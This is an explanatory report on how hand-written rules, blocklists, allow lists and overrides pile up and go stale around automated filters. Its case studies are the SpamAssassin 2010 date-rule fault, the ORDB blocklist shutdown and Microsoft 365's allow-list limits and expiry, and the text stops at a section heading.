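# Rules people add to AI systems: how filters, blocklists and overrides pile up, go stale and escape review

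## What rules people add to automated systems, and how they act on a decision

An added rule is a rule that a person writes around an automated system to change its decisions without retraining it. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes one that the social network Bluesky uses against accounts that spam T-shirt advertisements. The rule is about 20 lines of code and labels an account "spammer" if the account is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a web domain already known from spam. Many added rules are shorter, such as a mail administrator's entry for one sender who must always get through, or a single sentence that a company adds to its chatbot's instructions. Most added rules change the decisions of an underlying model, which is a trained classifier or language model.

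The most obvious reason to write rules is speed. Bluesky's rule runs on Osprey, a rules engine that the chat platform Discord built and released as open source through the nonprofit ROOST. Miller and Ayu's *Osprey* lists among the engine's requirements that new rules take effect in minutes, and Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* contrasts real-time responses with ones that take weeks. Retraining a model is one of the slower responses. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have sorted under a written policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. Policies have historically changed faster than moderation teams could update their models, according to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content.

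Retraining can also make a model worse. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental fraud detector at eBay that was trained only on transactions that earlier rules and a screening model had let through. The researchers tested it on a small group of transactions that the platform had approved regardless of their score. Even a carefully tuned round of further training lowered recall (the share of all fraud that the detector catches) by 7.7 percentage points at equal precision, while adding rules on top of the unchanged model raised it by 2.3 points. The older rules had helped determine which transactions the model could learn from, and more training on the same data repeated the bias.

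People also add rules to supply local knowledge that a classifier lacks. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (2018) describes a classifier that sends helpdesk e-mails to the right team. When managers rename, split or merge teams at short notice, the classifier has no examples of the new team, so a rule has to override it. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum with its own policy on posts about cheating in the game, which no general-purpose classifier would include.

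*Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Chimera, a Walmart system that sorts products into more than 5,000 types. One or two developers and two or three analysts typically looked after it. Once such a system ran steadily, managers often moved the developers to other projects, which left the analysts to respond first when accuracy fell. The analysts had little or no training in programming and could not repair a learning algorithm, but they could write simple rules, such as one that classifies any product with "ring" in its title as a ring. One analyst could write 30 to 50 of these in a day. Each rule was meant to correct the errors until a developer had time to fix the underlying fault.

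### Where a rule acts

A rule can act on the input, before the model runs. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich gives the example of a spam filter whose owners have already blocked a sender. He says the filter should just block the message, because there is no point in training a model to rediscover that. A guardrail is a filter or checking model that a company places before or after a language model to stop unwanted inputs or outputs. It acts on the input when it screens the user's request. Engineers can also turn a rule into one of the model's input features, as both Zinkevich and *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describe. They then have to train the model with that feature, and the rule becomes part of the model.

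A rule can also raise or lower a score. The model gives each item a number, matching rules adjust it, and the system acts if the result reaches a threshold. In a version described by Qu and colleagues at eBay, language models draft the rules and the team screens and calibrates them. Each rule has a "lift", which is the fraud rate among the high-scoring transactions it matches divided by the fraud rate among all transactions in that score range. A matching rule multiplies the odds of fraud by its lift. For example, a transaction that the model scores at 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. A rule with a lift of 2 raises the odds to 18 to 1, or a score of about 0.95. Whether that triggers an alert depends on the threshold. Switching the rules off restores the model's original score exactly. The team has so far tested this only by replaying past transactions.

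An override replaces the model's decision instead of contributing to it. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faulty machines in datacenters using both kinds of rule. Its standard rules add "badness" to a component's score, and engineers have to keep refining the amounts as data comes in. Its "high-confidence overrides" start a particular repair directly. An override is easier to write because engineers don't have to choose a point value, but a mistake in one does more damage because contrary evidence from the model can't outweigh it.

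The newest place to add a rule is the text of a prompt. A system prompt is text that a language model receives before the user's message and is trained to follow. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is one that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) examines content moderation of this type at Spotify, where the policy itself goes into the prompt and people change it by editing a document. However, turning paragraphs into bullet points or changing the punctuation can also change the model's decisions. A log can record whether a line of code matched an item, but it can't record when a sentence in a prompt took effect, because the model doesn't apply the sentence as a separate step. To find out whether the model applies the sentence as its writer meant it, people have to compare the model's decisions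 with human judgments.

### The order of the lists

Two of the commonest added rules are lists. A blocklist names words, senders, images or actions that the system always stops, and an allow list names those that it always lets through. "Always" cannot hold for both when an item is on both, so the system needs an order. A simple and common arrangement is:

Block if: not A and (B or s ≥ t)

Here A means the item is on the allow list, B means it matches the blocklist, s is the model's score, and t is the threshold.

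Take an invented message. A dental clinic writes to its supplier: "Please send another free sample of the whitening gel." The supplier's mail filter has the clinic on its allow list and the phrase "free sample" on its blocklist. The model gives the message a spam score of 0.35, and the threshold is 0.80. The part in brackets is true, because the phrase matches. But the clinic is on the allow list, so "not A" is false and the filter delivers the message. Now let the blocklist go first:

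Block if: B or (not A and s ≥ t)

The phrase matches, so the filter blocks the message, even though the lists, the model and the threshold are the same as before. The two formulas give different results only for items on both lists. There may be few of these, but nobody can predict what will happen to them from the lists alone. The model did not affect the result in either case. If a thief took over the clinic's account and sent a false invoice with a score of 0.97 and no blocked phrase, both versions would deliver it.

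Working systems have many more rules and settle conflicts by rank. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes payment-fraud systems at Feedzai in which a model scores each transaction and rules then accept it, decline it or send it to a human reviewer. When several rules match, the one with the highest priority decides. Switching off a high-priority rule therefore lets lower-priority rules decide some transactions, and a rule that performs poorly by itself may perform very well on the few cases that reach it. Some rules also add customers to a blocklist that other rules consult, so removing the first kind makes the second kind match fewer transactions, even though nobody has changed them. Chimera's designers reduced the problem of rule order by always running the rules that assign a product type before the rules that exclude one. Under certain assumptions, the order within each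 group then makes no difference.

When the blocklist runs first, the clinic's message is a false positive, a harmless item that a rule or model wrongly stops. Precision is the share of the items a rule stops that it was right to stop. A rule can have perfect precision and still add nothing, for example if its blocked word occurs only in messages that the model would score at 0.99 anyway. A better measure of what a rule adds is its rule-only hits, the items that it stops and the underlying model would have let through. The clinic's message is one, since its score of 0.35 is below the threshold. If most of a rule's rule-only hits are false positives, the system would do better without the rule. A team can count rule-only hits before any harm occurs by running the rule in log-only mode, which records matches without acting on them.

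### Four ways in which added rules fail

Rules accumulate in automated systems. Chimera held 20,459 rules in March 2014, after about two years in use. Discord ran 2,288 in December 2025, and an average event on the platform triggered about 500 of them. Bluesky's move to Osprey raised the number of new rules from 13 a month to 22. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes turning reviewers' comments into lines of an instruction file, and acknowledges that the rule set "grows monotonically" and so needs governance. A large rule set is not necessarily excessive, since a shop with 5,000 types of product may need thousands of rules. Better evidence of excess comes from Aparício and colleagues, who searched by computer for smaller sets of rules at two of Feedzai's clients. They found that about half the rules were enough to keep the original performance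 at one client, and about a fifth at the other. The remaining rules used computing time, and some sent transactions to human reviewers for no gain.

A rule can also go stale, meaning that its text is unchanged but it no longer does what its author intended, because the content, users, code or model have changed. When Walmart split the product type "pants" into "work pants" and "jeans", every rule for "pants" stopped applying. Across a set of rules, the result is rule drift, a gradually widening gap between what the rules do and what their owners believe or intend them to do.

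A stale rule is a different fault from a model whose accuracy declines. Engineers call the usual cause of that decline concept drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers. For example, spammers may adopt a new style, so that messages that look innocent to the model are now spam. This can happen in a system with no added rules. The same change can also make a rule stale, so the two faults often occur together. Engineers can tell them apart by running the model alone and the full system on the same recent, correctly labelled items. If the model alone has become worse, it may need retraining. If the model alone does well but the items flagged only by the rule have become false positives, the rule is stale, and retraining the model will not fix it.

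A rule can treat groups unequally from its first day. An honest newcomer to Bluesky from a listed country meets two of the three conditions of the T-shirt rule on arrival, while a newcomer from anywhere else meets one. The list may fairly reflect where the spam comes from, but it places the risk of error on people from certain countries, and Osprey lets any other rule reuse it. Overall figures can hide this kind of inequality. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated a fraud model that began to rely on a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Wrongful refusals rose from 11% to 25% among legitimate customers in one group and fell to 5% in the other, while the model's success at catching fraud barely changed. The simulation concerned a model, not an added rule, but in both cases a gain in one group can offset a loss in another and leave the total flat.

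Finally, the ease of adding rules makes them attractive but also helps them escape review. Before Osprey, a Bluesky analyst who wanted a new rule had to ask an engineer to put it into the program's code. Analysts now write rules themselves, which is faster but removes one occasion for a second person to read them. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues found that testing tens of thousands of rules one by one would cost too much, and that a shared test sample seldom includes the items that rarely used rules affect, so teams often settled for testing the rules as a group. Palla and colleagues point out that with prompts, organisations struggle even to track who changed the wording and when.

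### Technical debt

Engineers worried about this before language models took rules as text. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper from Google, applied the software engineering idea of "technical debt" to machine learning. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992 to describe the extra work that a quick solution creates later, which grows the longer people put it off.

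One example from Sculley and colleagues is the correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs an answer to a slightly different one, so it adds a small correction that takes the first model's output as its input. Someone later adds a correction to the correction. Each layer now depends on the errors of the layer below. Suppose a model scores a certain type of message 0.2 too low and a correction adds 0.2. If the team switches to a better model that scores those messages correctly, the system's scores for them will be 0.2 too high. Sculley and colleagues called this an "improvement deadlock", in which a more accurate part makes the system worse. The corrections they described were trained models, but a hand-written rule that adds points creates the same dependence and takes far less work to add.

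They also noted that people often set a threshold by hand for one version of a model, and that it may be wrong for the next. If a new version scored a stranger's harmless enquiry at 0.82 where the old one had scored it at 0.35, the supplier's filter would start to block it at the unchanged threshold of 0.80. They were also concerned that the lines of settings in a mature system can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code, yet engineers may treat the settings as an afterthought and not test them. As an example of the danger of obsolete code, they cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental branches in its software behaved unexpectedly. Their remedies included full review of every configuration change, tools to detect unused settings, and a team culture that rewards deleting things as much as improving accuracy.

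## SpamAssassin's date rule of 2010

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter that mail administrators install on their own servers. Most of it consists of small hand-written tests, such as one for a subject line in capital letters. Each test has a score. The program adds up the scores of all the tests a message matches and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. The default threshold is 5.0, which SpamAssassin's manual describes as "quite aggressive" and better suited to a single user than to an internet provider.

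People write the tests, but an optimiser chooses most of the scores. Volunteers sort their own mail by hand into spam and good mail, then run every test over it. For version 3.1, about 15 volunteers supplied roughly a million messages, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*. The optimiser looks for the scores that produce the fewest errors on this mail. A 2012 version of Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* gives a target of about one false positive in 2,500 good messages at the default threshold. SpamAssassin therefore resembles a model whose input features are rules.

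Each test has four scores. Administrators can switch on network tests, which consult outside services, and a Bayes filter, which learns from the mail its site receives. The best score for a test depends on which of these are running, so the optimiser produces one for each combination.

### "Grossly in the future"

SpamAssassin versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 included a contributed test called FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, described as "The date is grossly in the future." Such a test made sense because some spammers put a future date on their messages to keep them at the top of the mailbox, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (2010).

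The test searched a message's Date line for the pattern 20[1-9][0-9], which matches every year from 2010 to 2099. It was meant to detect future dates but never compared the date with the current one, so on 1 January 2010 it began matching current dates as well. Anyone who read the pattern could have predicted that day, whereas most rules go stale at a time nobody can predict.

Perl Hacks (2010) lists the rule's four scores as 2.075, 3.384, 3.554 and 3.188. They were high because good mail with a date far in the future is very rare. In January 2010, the developers' experimental test for dates far ahead of a message's arrival matched 0.2445% of spam and 0.0004% of good mail, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules* (2010). On mail from before 2010, a match was strong evidence of spam, so the optimiser's high scores were justified.

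On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match nearly all new mail. Gilbert Sebenste, a meteorologist at Northern Illinois University, found some of his incoming messages marked as spam that morning and posted the filter's report on one of them to a mailing list for the CentOS operating system. The message in Sebenste (2010) had matched two tests:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Date "grossly in the future" | 3.4 |
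| Subject line all in capitals | 1.8 |
| Total | 5.2 |
| Threshold | 5.0 |

The report listed the total score and the date rule's score, and the difference gives 1.8 for the capitals. The message was a rule-only hit and a false positive, and it would have scored far below the threshold without the date rule.

A good message that matched no other rule scored only 3.4 and still arrived. Good mail was lost when some other minor feature, such as a subject in capitals, pushed its score to the threshold of 5.0. In *SAY2K10 Doh* (jmason.ie, 2010), SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason described the effect as lowering that threshold to 1.5. He put the false positive rate at 2% over the first 13 hours of the year, about 50 times the target in the later score file. Other rules could offset the date rule because it added to a message's score instead of overriding the result. Another administrator told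 Sebenste that his own server had blocked no good mail that day because his trained Bayes filter had subtracted points from the same messages.

### A known fault that nobody had fixed in the released version

People had known about the fault for over a year before it struck. Mason wrote that Lee Maguire noticed it 14 months ahead, which means about November 2008. A comment in the project's bug tracker on 1 January 2010 dated the repair to only five months earlier, around the start of August 2009. Both dates can be right, because the first is for the discovery and the second is for the change to the code. Mason's account does not separate the two events, but a reader of LWN did, placing the discovery more than a year before the fault struck and the fix about half a year before. If so, the faulty rule remained uncorrected for eight or nine months after Maguire noticed it.

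Mason then made the change in the development version but forgot to copy it to the 3.2 branch, the stable release that administrators were using, and nobody else noticed. The project's wiki page for the rule had a note that the rule "will start matching legitimate dates from 2010-01-01". A bug report at Gentoo, another Linux distribution, quoted the note, and its future tense suggests that someone wrote it before that date.

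Mason, who by then worked on SpamAssassin only in his spare time, blamed his own inattention and the shortage of active developers. He also thought the optimiser should not give such high scores to simple rules unless a person had vetted them. This safeguard would work even if everyone forgot about a rule. With a limit of 1 point on unvetted rules, Sebenste's message would have scored 2.8 and arrived. The limit would also have let some spam through, since the higher score was justified until the end of 2009.

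Daryl O'Shea, who led the project, announced a fix the same day. It became available at around 19:00 UTC through sa-update, a program that downloads new rules, according to *NOTICE* (O'Shea, 2010). Administrators could also turn the rule off by adding one line to their settings that set its score to 0.

But many servers did not run sa-update. Lysis's bug report, *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, records that Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, left the daily download off by default. Ubuntu's maintainers therefore prepared corrected packages on 1 and 2 January. Red Hat took much longer. In *SpamAssassin new year 2010 issue with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX 0.0* (ritz, 2010), a developer first replied that administrators should turn on the nightly download and that no new package was necessary. A customer complained in December 2010 that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 still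 came with the faulty rule, and Red Hat issued a correction only in July 2011. By then the rule had been wrong for more than 18 months, although a repair had existed for nearly two years.

### What happened in 2020

The quick repair changed one character, making the pattern 20[2-9][0-9], which would begin to match ordinary mail on 1 January 2020 (Apache SpamAssassin, *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*, 2010). In the bug tracker, Per Jessen called the change a workaround that would "come back and bite again in 10 years". Another developer answered that they had years to fix it.

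The developers removed the date rule from the development version because it was largely redundant. SpamAssassin already had a better test, DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX, which compares the Date line with a Received line, where a mail server records when the message arrived. The test matches any message dated more than 96 hours after its arrival, whatever the year. The 2012 score file no longer lists the date rule, and in January 2014 Hardin (2014) moved a few useful parts out of the contributed file it came from, in preparation for deleting the whole file. An installation with current rules therefore no longer had the date rule in 2020, but a server with the 2010 repair and no later updates would have started penalising good mail again.

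The developers also tried to improve the 96-hour test by splitting it into ranges, such as four days to four months and more than four months. They voted to go ahead, but moved the ticket from one planned release to the next. By April 2015 someone had commented the new tests out.

### Why regular testing missed the fault

SpamAssassin tests its rules far more thoroughly than most of the systems in the previous section. Volunteers' computers run the whole rule set over freshly sorted mail, and the results include each rule's hit rate and its overlap with other rules. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes a nightly script that uses the previous day's accuracy figures to choose which rules to publish. SpamAssassin's code for this step requires a rule to qualify on each of the last three days, but the developers exempted new rules so that they could respond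 quickly to a sudden outbreak of spam.

The same process retires rules that gradually stop catching anything. A rule can move from experimental to good or poor and back again, and developers can copy a good one by hand into the core set or remove it, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle*. In the 2012 score file, well over a hundred rules have a score of 0, which switches them off. Many of them, judging by their names, were meant to catch misspellings that spammers once used to get past filters, such as "L0AN" and "P1LL".

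None of this could reveal the fault in the date rule, because every test used mail that had already arrived. The rule matched only dates from 2010 onwards, so it looked excellent on mail from 2007 and continued to do so through 31 December 2009. The nightly script also used the development version, which had contained the repaired pattern since about August 2009, so its figures were for a different rule from the one on most people's servers. A comment in Apache SpamAssassin's source code shows that the development version still had scores of up to 2.699 for the rule on 16 December 2009.

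An LWN reader pointed out that if a rule compares a message's date with today's date, its result on archived mail changes as the archive ages, so nobody can measure the rule properly. Another reader replied that the rule should instead compare the message's date with its arrival time, which the mail server records in the message and which never changes. The 96-hour test does this, so developers can check it on old mail.

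A developer could have found the fault with little effort by changing the date on an ordinary good e-mail to the following year and checking which tests now matched besides the one for future dates, or by running the filter with the computer's clock set forward. One Ubuntu tester did something similar after the event, with messages dated 2009, 2010 and 2020. Invented messages can show what rules will do under conditions that have not yet occurred, whereas the sorted mail shows how they perform on what people are sending now.

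### The practice in 2026

The project still rescores its rules regularly. Apache SpamAssassin (2025) records an automatic update of the scores on 29 November 2025. *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* (Hardin, 2026) describes a nightly job that starts at 02:25 UTC and uses logs from volunteers, who run the ordinary tests daily and the network tests on Saturdays. To avoid basing scores on too little mail, the job stops if it has fewer than 100,000 good messages.

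In April 2026 it had 66,682 for the network tests and stopped. The script was written to end at the first error, so it never reached the ordinary tests and published no update, which also held back any corrections to the rules. Hardin expected the system to recover within a week, and proposed that the job keep the old scores for whichever part failed and publish the rest.

The safeguard did its main job, since the existing scores stayed in use and no bad ones went out. But sa-update also carries urgent repairs, such as O'Shea's in 2010, which reached users within a day. If a rule had started to match all mail during that week in April 2026, the nightly job could not have delivered the correction. A project that sends routine changes and urgent repairs by the same route needs a way to send the repairs when the routine checks fail.

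### Blocklists whose owners have left

Some rules depend on information that somebody else maintains. Since 1997 mail servers have been able to check senders against public blocklists through the domain name system, the service that translates internet names into numerical addresses. The server sends the list a query containing the sender's address, and the list returns an address if the sender is on it or a reply that no such entry exists if not. An administrator sets this up with a line or two of configuration and may never look at it again.

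The Open Relay DataBase, or ORDB, listed mail servers that would forward messages for anyone, which spammers exploited. It closed on 18 December 2006. For the next 15 months queries to it timed out, and administrators who had left it in their settings had little reason to notice. On 25 March 2008 it began reporting every IP address as listed. *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) reported that servers still consulting it rejected all incoming mail. One rejection notice, for a message from Gmail, included a request to remove ORDB from the mail server. The next day, in *emails in jeopardy*, Aarnio (2008), a postmaster for the Linux kernel mailing lists, counted about a dozen recipient domains that were returning mail for this reason.

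Siles did not know why ORDB had changed its answers. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, explain that operators of other closed lists had usually done this to force administrators to stop sending queries. The document, also known as RFC 6471, records the consensus of an internet anti-spam research group. It says that tens of thousands of sites use the popular lists but do not monitor them well.

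ORDB and the date rule both failed by starting to match everything, but ORDB did far more damage to the servers in Siles's report, which used it as an override and lost all their incoming mail. The date rule added only about 3.5 of the 5 points needed to mark a message as spam, so most good mail still arrived. An administrator who gives an outside list a score instead of a veto limits the damage its owner, or a later owner, can do.

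When a blocklist shuts down, someone else can take over its domain name. This happened to open-whois.org, which a SpamAssassin test consulted. SpamAssassin's developers fixed the problem in July 2009, but in May 2010 a user on an openSUSE (2010) mailing list noted that the distribution had not updated its rules and still had the test. The same discussion concerned the date rule, which was also still active in openSUSE.

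RFC 6471 recommends that operators who close a blocklist give at least a month's warning, never list the whole internet, and keep the domain name registered indefinitely so that nobody else can misuse it. They can direct the remaining queries to addresses where no server exists. This slows down mail, which may alert administrators who still use the list, but the mail still gets through.

It also sets out a test that a mail server can run automatically. A working list of numerical addresses should always include 127.0.0.2 and never 127.0.0.1, neither of which belongs to a real outside sender. If 127.0.0.2 is missing, the list has stopped working. If 127.0.0.1 is present, the list probably matches every address and the server should ignore it, so this test would have caught ORDB on the first day.

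Lewis and Sergeant recommend expiry dates for individual entries, and Microsoft now applies them to some allow entries in its mail filters. Entries on a list that detects spam automatically can expire quickly, because the list will soon catch a sender who starts again. Entries that people add by hand may need to last longer, and Lewis and Sergeant ask operators to review them periodically. In their experience, some automated lists make more errors the longer it has been since the last detection.

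An operator who has lost interest in a list might not follow the document's advice. Lewis and Sergeant therefore hold the administrators who choose to use a list ultimately responsible, and tell them to keep checking that it works.

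## Allow lists in Microsoft's email filtering

Administrators can neglect their own allow lists as easily as the outside blocklists they consult. Microsoft filters mail for every organisation with mailboxes in Microsoft 365, and in 2020 it began to ignore some of its customers' exceptions.

Microsoft's filter combines trained models with other checks, such as opening a suspicious message in an isolated virtual environment to see what happens. It then gives the message a verdict. The main verdicts, in Microsoft's order of processing from most to least serious, are malware, high-confidence phishing, phishing, high-confidence spam, spam and bulk mail. A phishing message poses as someone the reader trusts in order to steal passwords or money. The customer's own settings apply only after the verdict.

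Customers can make exceptions in five main places, which Microsoft's *Create safe sender lists in EOP* ranks from most to least recommended:

| Exception | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| Tenant Allow/Block List | Listed senders, links or files, for the whole organisation |
| Mail flow rule | Messages that meet conditions an administrator writes |
| Outlook Safe Senders | Senders whom one user trusts, for that user's mailbox only |
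| IP Allow List | Mail from listed server addresses |
| Allowed senders and domains | Mail with a listed address or domain in its From line |

Unlike SpamAssassin's date rule, all five are overrides, but Microsoft now limits which verdicts they can override. Whether an allow or a block entry takes precedence depends on the list. If a user puts the same sender on both their safe list and their blocked list, the safe list takes precedence. In the Tenant Allow/Block List, the block entry does.

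### How one rescued message leaves a permanent gap

Suppose the filter stops a supplier's invoice and an administrator adds the supplier's domain to the allowed domains. The next invoice arrives, and the administrator forgets about the entry. But the list checks only the From address that the reader sees, which any sender can forge, and messages that match it also skip the authentication checks that would expose the forgery. Anyone who puts the supplier's domain in the From address can now get past the filter.

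Microsoft's guide tells administrators never to write a mail flow rule whose only condition is the sender's domain. The rule should also require the message to pass authentication. This stops forgeries, but messages from a thief who has taken over a supplier's real account would still get through.

Old exceptions can also become more dangerous even if nobody edits them. Saini (2021), a Microsoft employee, explains in the series of posts *Mastering Configuration in Defender for Office 365* that many customers carried their rules over from Exchange 2010 to Exchange 2013 and then to the online service. When they wrote those rules, the worst result of a generous exception might have been a spam message in someone's inbox. Phishing has since become the first step in more serious attacks, such as taking over a company's accounts.

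Saini gives three examples of what Microsoft found. A European organisation let 198 domains bypass the filters, and an Indian firm exempted more than 900 web addresses a week from the isolated test. An Asian company had exempted over 50,000 addresses that were already known to be phishing sites.

Microsoft estimated that 20% of phishing mail was reaching mailboxes because of poorly configured policies, often old ones that nobody had revisited. Saini doesn't explain the method or say whether this means a fifth of all phishing mail or a fifth of the phishing mail that got through. "Poorly configured" may also cover protections that customers never switched on. The figure is evidence of a large problem, but it doesn't measure the harm from allow lists alone. It also dates from before Microsoft had finished restricting those lists.

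Five years later, CIAOPS's *Exchange Online Protection anti-spam / anti-phish policy stacking* (2026) describes the same pattern at one customer after another. Someone changed a setting years ago, perhaps on advice from a forum, and never reviewed it. The author, a consultant, warns that such changes may be letting bad mail in and recommends Microsoft's preset policies instead.

One custom policy can also prevent another from taking effect, because Microsoft applies only the first policy of each type to a given recipient. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, policy A checks for messages that impersonate a particular person, and policy B checks for forged sender addresses. When a message does both, the filter classifies it as a forgery, because that check comes earlier in the fixed order. Policy A has priority but takes no action on forgeries, and policy B never runs. Neither policy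 stops the message, although each has a protection turned on that matches it.

### The "secure by default" limit

Microsoft announced on 13 November 2020 that it would ignore customers' exceptions for high-confidence phishing, as it already did for malware, starting with lists of allowed senders and domains. Office 365 for IT Pros' *EOP Escalates the Fight Against High-Confidence Phish* (2020) reported that the change would begin in December and reach all customers by the end of January 2021. Microsoft called the lists a "legacy way of filtering" and advised customers to write mail flow rules instead, which could be much more specific.

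By April 2021 the limit also covered Outlook Safe Senders and the IP Allow List. In August Microsoft extended it to mail flow rules, which it had recommended as the replacement nine months earlier. According to Saini, mail flow rules accounted for about 60% of the high-confidence phishing that customers' overrides affected, so the earlier steps had left most of the problem in place.

Microsoft left these rules until last because some customers used them to deliver malicious-looking mail on purpose. Companies send staff fake phishing messages as training, and security teams keep mailboxes that staff forward suspicious mail to. Microsoft first built a separate feature for these two uses, called advanced delivery, and scheduled it for July. Customers could then switch to this narrower exception before they lost the broad one. Because of these two uses, an unknown part of the 60% was deliberate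 and harmless.

Customers also lost some control over where the stopped mail goes. Under the original notice, which the IT news site Petri reproduced, they could still send high-confidence phishing to the Junk folder. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the service converts this setting to quarantine, a separate holding area from which, by default, only administrators can release such mail.

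### When exceptions still work

The limit applies only to the two most serious verdicts. An exception can still deliver a message that the filter classifies as ordinary phishing, high-confidence spam, spam or bulk mail. An attacker using a stolen supplier account can therefore benefit from an old allow entry if the filter flags a message with less certainty.

Exceptions can also deliver high-confidence phishing in three situations:

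- The customer has set up advanced delivery for a phishing simulation or a security team's mailbox.
- An administrator has reported a wrongly stopped message to Microsoft and asked to allow similar mail, which creates a stronger kind of allow entry.
- The customer's MX record, which tells other mail servers where to deliver its mail, points to another company's filter instead of Microsoft's.

In the third situation, where a customer has another filter in front of Microsoft's, mail flow rules, safe senders and allowed domains can all still let high-confidence phishing through. The customer may read that Microsoft ignores risky exceptions and wrongly assume that its own are harmless. In 2024 Microsoft also withdrew its ready-made alerts for phishing delivered because of a mail flow rule or an allowed IP address. Microsoft's *Four override alerts retire in August 2024* (2024) called them mostly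 redundant under secure by default, but they weren't redundant for customers with another filter in front, who would have to build their own.

### Expiry by date and by last use

Most kinds of allow entry in Microsoft's Tenant Allow/Block List expire by default, so administrators don't have to remember to remove them. For the older IP Allow List, Microsoft still asks administrators in its guide to review the entries regularly and remove those they no longer need.

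A fixed term was the simplest method, but it often ended too early. Allow entries typically lasted 30 days, after which the filter might block the same legitimate mail again. In 2022 Microsoft began extending an entry by 30 days at a time, up to 90 days from its creation, if the filter still classified the sender as malicious. If the filter had come to classify the sender as good, the service removed the entry. Microsoft later called this process "complex" and "non-transparent".

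In mid-2024 it introduced the option to remove an allow entry 45 days after its last use, as Microsoft's *Tenant Allow/Block Lists will support entry removal* (2024) announced. This is now the default. Microsoft's documentation gives these terms for senders:

| Entry | Default end | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed sender | 45 days after last use | 1 day, 7 days, or a date up to 30 days ahead |
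| Blocked sender | After 30 days | 1 day, 7 days, a date up to 90 days ahead, or never |
| Allowed or blocked spoofed sender | Never | None |

Allowed links and files have the same 45-day default. Microsoft's page on "secure by default" still gives the older 30-day term, but Microsoft's reference for *New-TenantAllowBlockListItems*, the command that creates entries, lists 45 as the only accepted number of days after last use.

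The "last use" date on an allow entry changes only when the filter classifies the sender, link or file as malicious and the entry overrides that classification. The date therefore records the last time the exception changed the outcome, much as rule-only hits show what a blocking rule adds. For a block entry, the date changes whenever the blocked item appears, so it can't show whether the filter would have stopped the item by itself.

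Khan (2024) gives an example in *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries*. An administrator creates an allow entry on 1 July. The filter classifies the sender as malicious through 29 July, and each message during that time renews the entry. From 30 July the filter classifies the sender as clean, so messages still arrive but no longer count as uses. The service removes the entry on 12 September, 45 days after 29 July. An entry that never overrides the filter is removed 45 days after its creation.

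An administrator can submit a stopped message to Microsoft, confirm that it is clean and choose to allow it. The service then creates allow entries for whatever triggered the filter, which might be the sender, a link or both. The report also helps to correct the filter. Later messages still have to pass the other checks. Since March 2025 administrators have also been able to create entries for senders and links without a report, but these cannot override any verdict more serious than ordinary phishing, according to Microsoft's *Create allow entries directly in the Tenant Allow/Block List* (2025).

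However, an entry can go unused either because the filter has improved or because the sender hasn't written. A reader of Khan's post asked about a sender who writes on 1 August and next on 1 October. Under the 45-day rule, the entry would disappear in mid-September, and the filter could stop the October message. A supplier who invoices every three months could lose its exception before every invoice. The alerts may not show which reason applies. In *system has learned from the submission / mail is automatically allowed*, underQualifried (2025) asked about an alert which stated that the system had learned from a submission, and the reply explained that the entry had gone unused for 45 days.

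The opposite error, keeping a harmful entry, is more dangerous. If a thief takes over an allowed account and the filter marks the thief's messages as ordinary phishing, the entry still lets them through, and each delivery counts as a use that postpones the entry's removal. Expiry by last use removes only unused exceptions, so an exception that regularly overrides the filter needs a person to check which of the two is right.

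Some senders may never be clearly clean. Bennett (2025), in *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, described an organisation that relied on DocuSign, an online document-signing service that criminals also use for phishing. Every 45 days its staff stopped receiving DocuSign messages and Bennett had to allow the domain again. A volunteer moderator replied that the filter was supposed to learn within that time and suggested opening a support ticket. Continuous use should have renewed an entry with the last-use setting, so the filter may have stopped flagging DocuSign messages for a while and then started again.

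Allow entries for spoofed senders never expire. Each one lets a particular outside server send mail in someone else's name, as a newsletter company might do for its client. The entry covers only that combination of name and server, which limits the risk, but it remains after the client switches to another newsletter company unless someone deletes it. Administrators can also create permanent allow entries for IP addresses and for links in phishing simulations. The list shows who last modified each entry, but administrators don't have to include a note explaining why it exists.

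With a permanent block entry in this list, Microsoft keeps marking mail from the blocked sender as high-confidence phishing, and the customer's staff can't write to that sender either. If even one recipient of an outgoing message is blocked, the service blocks the message for all of them.

### Who decides about the customer's mail

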